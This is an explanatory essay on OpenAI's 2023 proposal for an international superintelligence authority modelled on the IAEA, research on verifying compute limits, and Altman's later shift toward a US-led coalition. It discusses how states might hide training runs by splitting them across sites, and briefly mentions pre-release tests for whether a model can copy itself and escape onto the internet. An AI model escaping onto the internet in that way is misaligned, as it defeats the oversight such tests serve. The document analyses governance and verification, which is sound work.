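# OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international superintelligence authority and how its position changed

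## What did OpenAI propose in May 2023, and could it work?

On May 22, 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed that an international authority eventually inspect the world's most powerful AI projects and, where necessary, restrict them. They modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has promoted civilian nuclear energy and checked that states do not divert it to weapons.

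The three were Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Their post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), is only about 800 words. Altman also cited the founding of the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate that month, as Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The post has since become a standard for judging Altman's call in 2024 for a US-led coalition and OpenAI's return in 2026 to the idea of an international body.

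### The three ideas

OpenAI defined superintelligence only as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The closest thing to a measure in its post was a forecast that, within ten years, AI systems could conceivably outdo experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. OpenAI attached no probability to this. It argued that a possible existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, calls for action in advance, and it named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies that posed such a possible risk.

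OpenAI's first idea was coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project and fold many existing efforts into it. Or the developers could agree, with the new authority's backing, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI, itself one of the companies competing at the frontier, gave no figure for this limit and did not explain how anyone would measure a year's growth.

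The second idea was an international authority with jurisdiction over any effort above a threshold in capability or in resources such as compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Compute has a practical advantage as a trigger because developers can estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run will take before they start it, whereas they learn what a model can do only by testing it. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a developer deploys a system and set rules for its security.

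OpenAI suggested two steps towards creating the agency. Companies could voluntarily start doing what it might one day require, and individual countries could then implement those requirements. OpenAI also wanted to limit the agency's scope. Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold, where OpenAI placed the systems of 2023, would not need licences or audits. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country.

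OpenAI's third idea was technical research on making a superintelligence safe, which it covered in two sentences and called an open question. This leaves a gap in the plan for an authority, because inspectors testing for compliance with safety standards need standards that have been shown to work.

The post doesn't list members, set a voting rule or specify a penalty, and it doesn't mention the United States or China by name. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that they did not yet know how to design it. They called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers keeps growing. They wrote that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

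If falling costs and a growing number of developers make a ban unenforceable, they may also prevent an inspectorate from enforcing a threshold. OpenAI addresses this in one sentence, saying that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way".

### How the IAEA does it

The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Most of its inspection work rests on agreements with individual states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign one, as the Arms Control Association explains in its guide to the system. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, fifteen years before the treaty that made inspections compulsory for most of the world, whereas OpenAI was working with a ten-year horizon.

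Under such a safeguards agreement, the state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that the declaration is correct and complete. According to the IAEA, inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, verify the stock, and install tamper-proof seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Routine inspections cover fixed points in a plant through which material should flow. If a state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities.

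Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked only at what states had declared, which let Iraq run its weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA responded with environmental sampling, which detects minute traces of nuclear material. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually on 24 hours' notice.

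Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, which must report to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state does not correct the breach, the board can cut off assistance and ask for materials and equipment back, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. The Statute gives the agency no means of forcing a state to comply. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the IAEA verifies and states enforce. VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. In September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, added that the Council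 would probably take no concrete action, because Russia and China are allies of Iran and hold vetoes.

The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Each has voluntarily signed one that covers selected civilian facilities.

| Feature | At the IAEA | In OpenAI's 2023 proposal |
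|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium, plutonium and other nuclear material | Compute, with energy use as a second sign |
| Who must submit | Treaty members without nuclear weapons; the five recognised weapon states choose what to open | "Any effort" above the threshold |
| Declarations | States report their stocks | None mentioned; Baker and colleagues would have owners declare large clusters and their uses |
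| Inspection | Audits, seals, cameras, sampling, visits | Inspection of systems, audits, safety tests |
| Limits on civilian work | Few; the state decides how much nuclear power to build | Limits on deployment, rules on security |
| After a breach | Report to the Security Council | None mentioned |
| What members get in return | Help with civilian nuclear technology | None mentioned |

The row on who must submit to inspection shows a problem with the IAEA model. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power, and IAEA rules exempt both from compulsory inspection. An exact copy of the agency would therefore exempt most of the projects that worried OpenAI. OpenAI asked for compulsory inspection of the great powers, which the IAEA has never had the authority to impose. The closer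 precedent is bilateral arms control, in which American and Soviet institutions checked each other directly, as Baker and colleagues note.

The IAEA offers reactors, medicine and expertise to states that accept inspectors. Law and Ho suggested in 2023 that AI governance might learn from this double mission. OpenAI's 2023 post discusses many benefits of superintelligence but offers no specific benefit to countries that join.

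### Tracking compute and energy: a worked example

A hypothetical training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 100,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip made for AI. This cluster is large but realistic, since Baker and colleagues estimated that frontier development was near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The example assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the servers and network.

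- Time: 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.
- Power: 100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts.
- Energy over the run: about 97 gigawatt-hours.

The chip figures are consistent with published specifications and estimates. NVIDIA's datasheet gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That peak assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. Without it the peak is about half as high, so 400 trillion is roughly 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum. NVIDIA lists a maximum power draw of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip before cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and close to 150 with servers and network.

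OpenAI never gave a number for its threshold, so we can't tell whether the run in the example would cross it. Later proposals set bans at levels that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects these proposals. One bans training above 10²⁴ operations, another bans it above 10²⁵, and two others ban it only above 10²⁷ but require a licence from 10²⁵. The run in the example would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two.

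A 140-megawatt site is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier of satellite images that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. The big sites are recognizable by their cooling equipment. Electricity records would show a heavy load that barely changes between day and night for a month, but not what the load was for. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines look much the same on a meter, as do data centers that are answering customers' questions instead of training a model. This is one reason Baker and colleagues would keep accounts of AI chips rather than electricity.

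First, more efficient algorithms would make training runs harder to detect. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability a hundredfold, the same 29-day training run would take 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts. At that size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the rooftop cooling units resemble those of a hospital or supermarket. A fixed compute threshold would miss the run even if inspectors were in the building, because 10²⁴ operations would fall below it.

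A developer can also spread the work across several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw 7 megawatts per site, below the 10-megawatt threshold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that wanted to cheat to do something like this. They suggest tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers.

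The method cannot detect copying of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are all someone needs to have the model. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after a developer publishes them, can skip the training run, so there is no month of heavy load to detect. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. The only part of the 2023 proposal that addresses copying is the authority's say over levels of security, which no longer helps once the weights have leaked.

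So tracking compute works best against the largest and newest projects, and for a limited time. Baker and colleagues accept this, and think holding back any given capability indefinitely is probably not viable. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier so that defenders can prepare before a new ability spreads. That goal is more modest than OpenAI's comparison with the IAEA suggests, but it fits a proposal that exempted everything below the frontier.

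### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Specialists in nuclear policy answered OpenAI within weeks, and most disliked the nuclear comparison. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that a country cannot build a bomb without plutonium, highly enriched uranium or tritium. These materials leave unique signatures, so inspectors can detect even tiny traces. AI, they argued, is software with countless uses, and the growth of open-source models makes it nearly impossible to contain. They preferred a body like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee product releases, and an international panel like the one for climate change.

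This argument is right about finished models but much weaker about training runs. Afina and Lewis granted that training can require supercomputers with tremendous processing power, and OpenAI set its threshold at the training stage. The 2023 post had also excluded most of the mass-market applications they worried about. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear analogy overall but concede that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are a finite physical input that few actors control. According to the United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), compute is among the most promising things to verify, while nobody can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for an outside party.

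However, the objection is still partly right, because a chip retains no physical trace of what it has computed. Inspectors can swab a wall at an enrichment plant to learn what happened there months earlier, but they have no comparable test for a data center unless someone installed recording equipment beforehand.

Klyman and Piliero also argue that safe and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. A state can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check enrichment levels. But an AI system that helps chemists find a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. OpenAI's proposal avoids this problem by basing its threshold on size instead of purpose. However, the number of computing operations is only a proxy for danger, and Baker and colleagues warn that a rule based on it may fail to capture what policymakers want to prevent.

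Stewart (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, raised a problem that better sensors would not solve. States built the nuclear regime because they agreed on the threat. Stewart wrote in June 2023 that nobody had yet established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world, and that states would not act together without a consensus. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which even rivals cooperated deeply and fairly fast. But if cooperation depends on such events, the agency might have to wait for a disaster or a near miss, and OpenAI made its proposal precisely to avoid waiting for one.

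Stewart's article also stressed that private companies dominate AI, according to a short summary by Digital Watch, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* This seems the least serious of the objections. Governments already impose rules on companies in their territory, and Baker and colleagues assume they would do the same for AI. Watson's *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed* makes the harsher complaint stated in its title. Afina and Lewis, by contrast, called the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Both admirers and critics of the agency can therefore oppose copying it for AI, though for opposite reasons.

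### Verification research in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 post had one sentence on feasibility. Researchers have since added much more detail. One of them is Miles Brundage, who is thanked in the post's acknowledgments and co-wrote the report by Baker and colleagues. That report starts from an IAEA framework and divides verification into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centers did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centers.

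For the answers, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept traffic between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the three that rely on hardware would probably be open to cheating until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, while most other methods need years of work.

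Some of that engineering is under way. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes equipment that owners could add to existing data centers. Network taps record what goes in and out. Both sides then rerun the declared work on computers they trust and compare results, without either having to reveal its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method that records traffic at the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world. This provides raw evidence of what known machines did but does not cover undeclared ones.

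Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty to fail first on undeclared machines. New chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. Outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The upper end of that range is the size of the whole cluster in the worked example.

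Even so, the technical outlook is better than the critics of 2023 expected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. It finds the prospects worse for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the obstacles are largely political.

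Politics may also decide whether anyone uses the right to inspect. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, points out that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. The proposed remedy is an automatic trigger, so that an anomaly in compute would prompt an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. The suspect could still refuse to let the inspectors in. Iran, as Murphy reported, has not let the IAEA back into the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. Iran has to rely on its friends' vetoes in the Security Council, while the United States and China could use their own to block action against them.

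## How did Altman's position change between 2023 and 2025?

Altman was still calling for an international agency on May 10, 2024, almost a year after the 2023 proposal. Eleven weeks later, in a Washington Post op-ed, he called for a US-led coalition and listed the agency as one option among several. OpenAI's 2025 submissions to the White House leave the agency out. Altman's position changed more sharply on domestic regulation. In 2023 he asked Congress to make companies test powerful models before release, and in 2025 he told senators that requiring such tests would be disastrous.

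### The Senate hearing and the world tour, May and June 2023

On May 16, 2023, six days before OpenAI published its proposal, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms, Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing as AI approached AGI, not for the models of that time.

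Altman was describing an American agency. Durbin raised the international question, pointing out that a US agency would have no say over AI built elsewhere. Altman answered that the United States "should lead here and do things first", but that an effective system needed something global. He cited the IAEA as a precedent and admitted that the idea sounded naive. He thought it could work because the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive AI chips and US power over the companies involved could let Washington set standards that other countries would need to join.

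Even in 2023, Altman was not imagining a body that nations would found as equals. When Senator Lindsey Graham objected that no world organization would get this right without dealing with China, Altman replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", provided that some set of controls had global effect. In his even more cautious written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked policymakers to consider licensing on a global scale and to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms". He also wrote that AI should develop with democratic values in mind and that OpenAI would help to maintain US leadership. The 2024 op-ed gave both themes far more weight. Still, after the 2023 hearing, the Associated Press (2023) understood Altman to want a regulator, "preferably an international one".

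OpenAI's post of May 22 dropped the American framing and put the international authority at the center. Altman was by then on a world tour, and in Abu Dhabi in early June he again cited the IAEA as an example. On June 12 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favor an AI agency modeled on the IAEA, but added that only member states could create one.

### Still for an agency, February to May 2024

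Altman repeated the recommendation on February 13, 2024, in a video address to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to Gulf News' *WGS 2024* (2024), he said a global system of oversight would be essential at some point, and he often used the IAEA as his example. Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024) reports that he connected the agency to auditing and safety measures for the most powerful systems, so his position still included the content of the 2023 proposal.

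Altman also looked beyond the United States for leadership on AI. Newman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI* that Altman had suggested the United Arab Emirates could be the world's "regulatory sandbox", a place to test AI under controlled conditions, and could later lead on global rules. The UAE is a federation of monarchies, yet five months later Altman was dividing the world into democratic and authoritarian camps on AI.

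Altman called for the coalition on May 7, in a webinar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Asked who should build AI infrastructure and who should govern it, he said he would like "a, US led coalition, but a fairly broadly inclusive one", according to the transcript of Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024). He said this was his own view, not OpenAI's. He thought that letting only the United States build data centers would not work because the rest of the world would be unhappy about it. He could imagine many countries building them and accepting "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic harms, as countries have done for nuclear material. He also hoped for an agreement with China on the highest-level safety issues.

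In the same conversation, Altman moved away from using compute as a trigger for regulation, which was part of the 2023 proposal. He agreed with the aim of sparing start-ups and open-source projects, but he thought much smaller models might one day do "quite impactful things". He preferred safety tests that would show directly whether a powerful model could do harm. The change is reasonable because better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold, but inspectors would no longer know before training starts which projects to watch.

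Three days later, on the All-In podcast, Altman backed the agency again. He expected frontier systems to become capable of significant global harm within years rather than decades. He wanted "an international agency looking at the most powerful systems and ensuring reasonable safety testing", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says an international agency should monitor the 'most powerful'* (2024). He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he thought anything lawmakers wrote would be wrong within 12 months. He was "super nervous" about regulatory overreach but accepted that governments could also err by doing too little.

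In one week, Altman endorsed both a US-led coalition and an international agency, and apparently saw no conflict between them. The coalition would determine who builds AI, and the agency would check the most dangerous systems. So it is hard to treat the op-ed as a sudden conversion. Altman already held most of its ideas in May, and by July he had changed his view of which ones were important.

### The op-ed of July 25, 2024

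In *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI and its benefits around the world, or authoritarian governments would use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. But 14 months earlier, OpenAI had proposed a third option, an international authority over every project above a threshold, whichever country it was in.

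The danger Altman described had also changed. In 2023 OpenAI worried that superintelligence could threaten humanity's survival no matter who built it, but in the op-ed Altman worried about who would take the lead in AI. If authoritarian governments did, he expected them to spy on their own citizens, make new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data. He did not use the words "superintelligence" or "existential".

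His remedy was a "U.S.-led global coalition of like-minded countries", and he set American government and industry four tasks:

- **Security:** protect model weights and training data from hackers, so that the coalition keeps its lead.
- **Infrastructure:** build far more data centers and power plants, and train more engineers and researchers.
- **Commercial diplomacy:** settle how export controls and foreign investment rules will work, including which chips, data and code can go into data centers abroad.
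- **Global norms:** find new ways for the world to agree on how to develop and deploy AI, with a particular focus on safety.

Security is part of both the 2023 proposal and the op-ed, but for different reasons. The authority proposed in 2023 would have required strong security because a stolen superintelligence is dangerous in anyone's hands. In the op-ed, the purpose of security is to stop rivals from catching up.

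Altman discussed the agency as part of the topic of global norms. He wrote that he had spoken before about something like the IAEA for AI, "but that is just one potential model", and then described two others.

The first would link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up, and add an investment fund to help countries expand their computing capacity. To draw on the fund, a country would have to commit to "democratic AI protocols". The fund would give countries a reason to join, which the 2023 proposal lacked. The IAEA's help with nuclear technology does the same, but its members accept inspections in return, and Altman did not mention inspections. The safety institutes of 2024 tested models largely by agreement with the developers and could not stop a release.

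His other model was ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's addresses. The US government established it in 1998 and gave up its oversight role in 2016. It is now an independent nonprofit with representatives from around the world. ICANN is a good example of a global body that began under American control, but it was not designed to judge whether anything connected to the internet is dangerous, so it is a poor model for a safety regulator. The handover also took 18 years, much longer than OpenAI's ten-year horizon.

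As Altman described them, none of the three models includes inspections, audits, licences, limits on deployment, or a threshold above which special rules would apply.

Two points in the op-ed suggest that Altman had not simply reversed his position. He wanted to ensure a role for the global south and other nations "historically left behind", which the 2023 post had not mentioned. He also wrote that global norms would "require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". Dialogue is less than the inspection of Chinese data centers, but it goes beyond a coalition of like-minded countries. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no third option, because an agreement between the United States and China on safety norms would be one.

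The op-ed's omissions are not necessarily retractions, since OpenAI's post was about superintelligence and the op-ed was about competition in the AI of the next few years. Altman never wrote that an international agency was a bad idea. He did make his priorities clear, though, writing that finding the right decision-making body was important but that "the bottom line" was that democratic AI had a lead over authoritarian AI. The day before publication he told Axios, "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here". Ma (2024), summarizing the four tasks for Fortune in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*, mentioned ICANN but not the IAEA.

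### What OpenAI asked of government in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI turned the op-ed's themes into detailed requests. In January it published an economic programme, *AI in America* (OpenAI, 2025). In March Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, answered the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In August OpenAI (2025) wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and in October Lehane (2025) sent the White House a second submission. These are company documents, not Altman's own words, but they show what OpenAI wanted from governments when it could ask for anything.

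| 2025 | Main requests on safety and regulation | Role for other countries |
|---|---|---|
| January, OpenAI | Voluntary testing with federal agencies, in return for exemption from state rules on the same risks | A "US-led international coalition" working toward shared safety standards; a "Compact for AI" among allies |
| March, Lehane | The same exchange, with liability protections | Export rules in three tiers, with China in the lowest; the compact again |
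| August, OpenAI | California should accept a federal safety agreement, or the EU's code of practice, as compliance with its own rules | State rules should match national and "emerging global" standards |
| October, Lehane | One federal "front door" for testing, still voluntary | US officials should guard against "burdensome international regulations" |

None of them includes an international authority. The closest thing is the January coalition, which OpenAI presented as one of its alternatives to a "growing patchwork of state and international regulations" that might hold back American companies. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted an international body because the risk would cross borders, but now it wanted international cooperation partly because other countries' regulations would affect American companies.

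The Compact for AI resembles the investment fund in the op-ed. Allies would get easier access to capital and supply chains, agree on some common security standards and compete jointly against China's infrastructure alliances. The standards would protect data centers and technology from theft, but nobody would inspect the AI models members train.

China's place in OpenAI's proposals changed most between July 2024 and March 2025. Altman had called for an ongoing dialogue with China, but Lehane's first submission treated it only as a competitor. He placed China and its few allies in the bottom tier, with no access to "democratic AI systems", and described the "Total Addressable Market", a marketing term, as the entire world minus those countries. He also wanted the United States to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei's chips.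 He justified this approach by citing DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as evidence that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

OpenAI didn't ask for a safety agreement between the United States and China, although the export policy it proposed, which dealt with commerce rather than superintelligence, wouldn't have prevented one. Graham had warned Altman in 2023 that global controls would fail without China. By 2025, the company's proposals for the rest of the world started by excluding China.

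On May 7, 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build domestic data centers in coordination with the US government. It asks partner countries to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. The first partner was the UAE. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had suggested that the country take a leading role in talks on a global AI watchdog.

The next day he returned to the Senate for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". His opening statement was about infrastructure, American innovation and his childhood in St. Louis, and he did not mention an international body. According to the summary in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Altman said under questioning that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, he replied,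 "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his testimony two years before.

Altman's positions in 2023 and 2025 are hard to reconcile. He told Hirono in 2023 that licences were for systems approaching AGI. Two months before Altman spoke out against compulsory testing in 2025, Lehane wrote to the White House that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence". By OpenAI's own account, then, the time for licences was getting closer, which weakens the defence that such systems had not yet arrived. A better defence is that Altman objected to a broad rule for all developers and would have accepted a narrow one for the most powerful models. But OpenAI's 2025 submissions do not ask for a narrow rule, and in March Lehane described federal testing as "purely voluntary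 and optional".

The August letter complicates this a little. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, and it now offered that signature to California as proof of good conduct. So the company was willing to work under a foreign regulator's framework, at least where European law already applied to it. The alternative proof was an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June. In March, Lehane had suggested "reimagining" the institute as a contact point for companies. The institute had been an obvious choice as the American member of the network of safety institutes that Altman proposed in 2024.

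Lehane's October submission is mostly about electricity. He wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51, and he urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. International rules come up near the end, in a list of jobs for CAISI. Lehane wanted CAISI to work with the State Department and other agencies to give the United States consistent representation in the bodies that set international standards. His stated purpose was to protect American companies from burdensome regulation.

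## How have commentators explained the change?

In July 2024 Altman explained why he wanted a US-led coalition, but not why the international agency had become "just one potential model". He told Axios (2024) that governments were not treating AI seriously enough and that OpenAI would "proudly work with" whoever won the presidency that November. Commentators have had to infer why his position changed, and most think he wanted public money and light regulation. There is good evidence that he did, but those motives fit his 2023 position almost as well as his 2024 one, so they don't fully explain the change.

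### Commercial interest

Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", an industry that a government supports because national power seems to depend on it. Bade said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that every emerging technology sector makes this pitch for subsidies. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that Altman's op-ed asked for more data centers without mentioning their effect on the climate. She also noted that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies but ignored the complaint that those companies had stolen the data from its creators.

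Bade is right about the requests, because more power plants and clearer export rules would directly help a company that needs data centers at home and customers abroad. The omissions Mitchell points out are weaker evidence about the agency, because OpenAI didn't discuss the climate or copyright in its 2023 post either.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, published *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* on the day the op-ed appeared. In it, executive director Jason Green-Lowe agreed with Altman on cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety part "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never delivers. Green-Lowe said Altman wanted investments that would benefit his business and had only vague suggestions about an international organization in the distant future. That is a fair description of the op-ed,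 but the 2023 post wasn't urgent either, since it said only that the world would "eventually" need an authority.

By October, the Center for AI Policy was attacking Altman's character. Its *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) says that Altman impressed congressional offices in 2023 by calling for regulation, but that OpenAI then tripled its lobbying spending and Altman began asking for subsidies for chip factories and data centers instead. The group used this history to support the journalist Robert Wright's claim that Altman does and says whatever will maximize his power.

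The change in what Altman asked for is documented, but the claim about his character is an inference. The group supports it partly by saying that Altman lost interest in existential risk after Elon Musk, an early funder, left OpenAI. That timing is wrong, because Musk left in 2018 and Altman co-signed a post about existential risk five years later.

Wright (2025), in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, tried to test the commercial explanation, which he called "just a hypothesis". If AI companies raise alarm about China to win subsidies and avoid regulation, the most alarmed company should also ask for the most help. Wright gave ChatGPT the submissions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had sent to the Trump administration and asked it to rank them by how much alarm they raised and how much help they requested. ChatGPT ranked OpenAI first on both.

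The test is entertaining but weak. With only three companies, the same one would top two unrelated lists a third of the time. Wright admitted that the second places seemed to be a problem for his hypothesis, but argued that they supported it. A company that sincerely feared a Chinese lead would also ask for more power plants.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, was even angrier. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, about the company's January 2025 programme, he wrote that the rhetoric made him physically ill. He concluded that "OpenAI wants no enforced constraints on their behavior, and they want our money." Yet he agreed with most of the requests, including those for more electricity. He mainly objected to the offer of voluntary federal tests in exchange for exemption from state rules. His analysis is useful here because he recognises that a policy can benefit OpenAI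 and still be a good idea.

### Washington and China

Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, said in an interview with Kuo (2025), *Why AI Companies Are 'Modern-Day Empires'*, that OpenAI, like much of Silicon Valley, had realized that the best way to remove political obstacles was to "evoke the China card". She gave the op-ed as an example. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describing an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

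Donald Trump's election and the release of DeepSeek's R1 are the two events most likely to have taught OpenAI this lesson, but both came too late to explain the op-ed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| May 22, 2023 | OpenAI proposes an international authority |
| May 7, 2024 | Altman calls for a US-led coalition |
| July 21, 2024 | President Biden leaves the election race |
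| July 25, 2024 | Altman's op-ed appears |
| November 5, 2024 | Trump wins the election |
| January 13, 2025 | OpenAI publishes its economic programme, without the agency |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office and DeepSeek releases R1 |
| March 2025 | Lehane cites R1 and puts China in the bottom tier for exports |

GZERO Media suggested another reason for the op-ed's timing: Kamala Harris had just replaced Biden and the election had become a toss-up, so Altman may have decided to publish detailed proposals instead of waiting for a hands-off Republican government. This could explain why the op-ed appeared that week, but Altman had already called for the coalition in May, when Biden was still the candidate.

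Altman could already see under Biden that Washington cared about China. Biden's officials had imposed the chip controls, and they grew more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who found that "every background conversation" with Biden's top team came back to China. But the controls were already seven months old when OpenAI proposed an authority over every country's projects. If pressure from Washington changed Altman's mind, it must have grown considerably in the following year, and nobody has identified why.

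Altman had also used the argument before. According to the New Yorker, as Transformer relays it, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If the report is right, Altman was talking about a race with China six years before he proposed the authority, so the position that needs explaining is his internationalism in 2023.

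The view that OpenAI adapted to Washington explains its 2025 documents much better. Lehane was answering a request from the Trump administration, and his March submission mentions China more than 30 times. He invoked rivalry with China even when asking for looser copyright limits on training data. Other companies made the same kind of case, which weakens any explanation that depends on Altman's personality. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly the industry took up national security language in its responses, and quotes Google on a "global AI competition".

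None of this shows that Altman's beliefs changed. Companies choose arguments to persuade the officials they are writing to, so OpenAI's submissions are good evidence of what it wanted but don't reliably show what it feared.

### A proposal that cost OpenAI little

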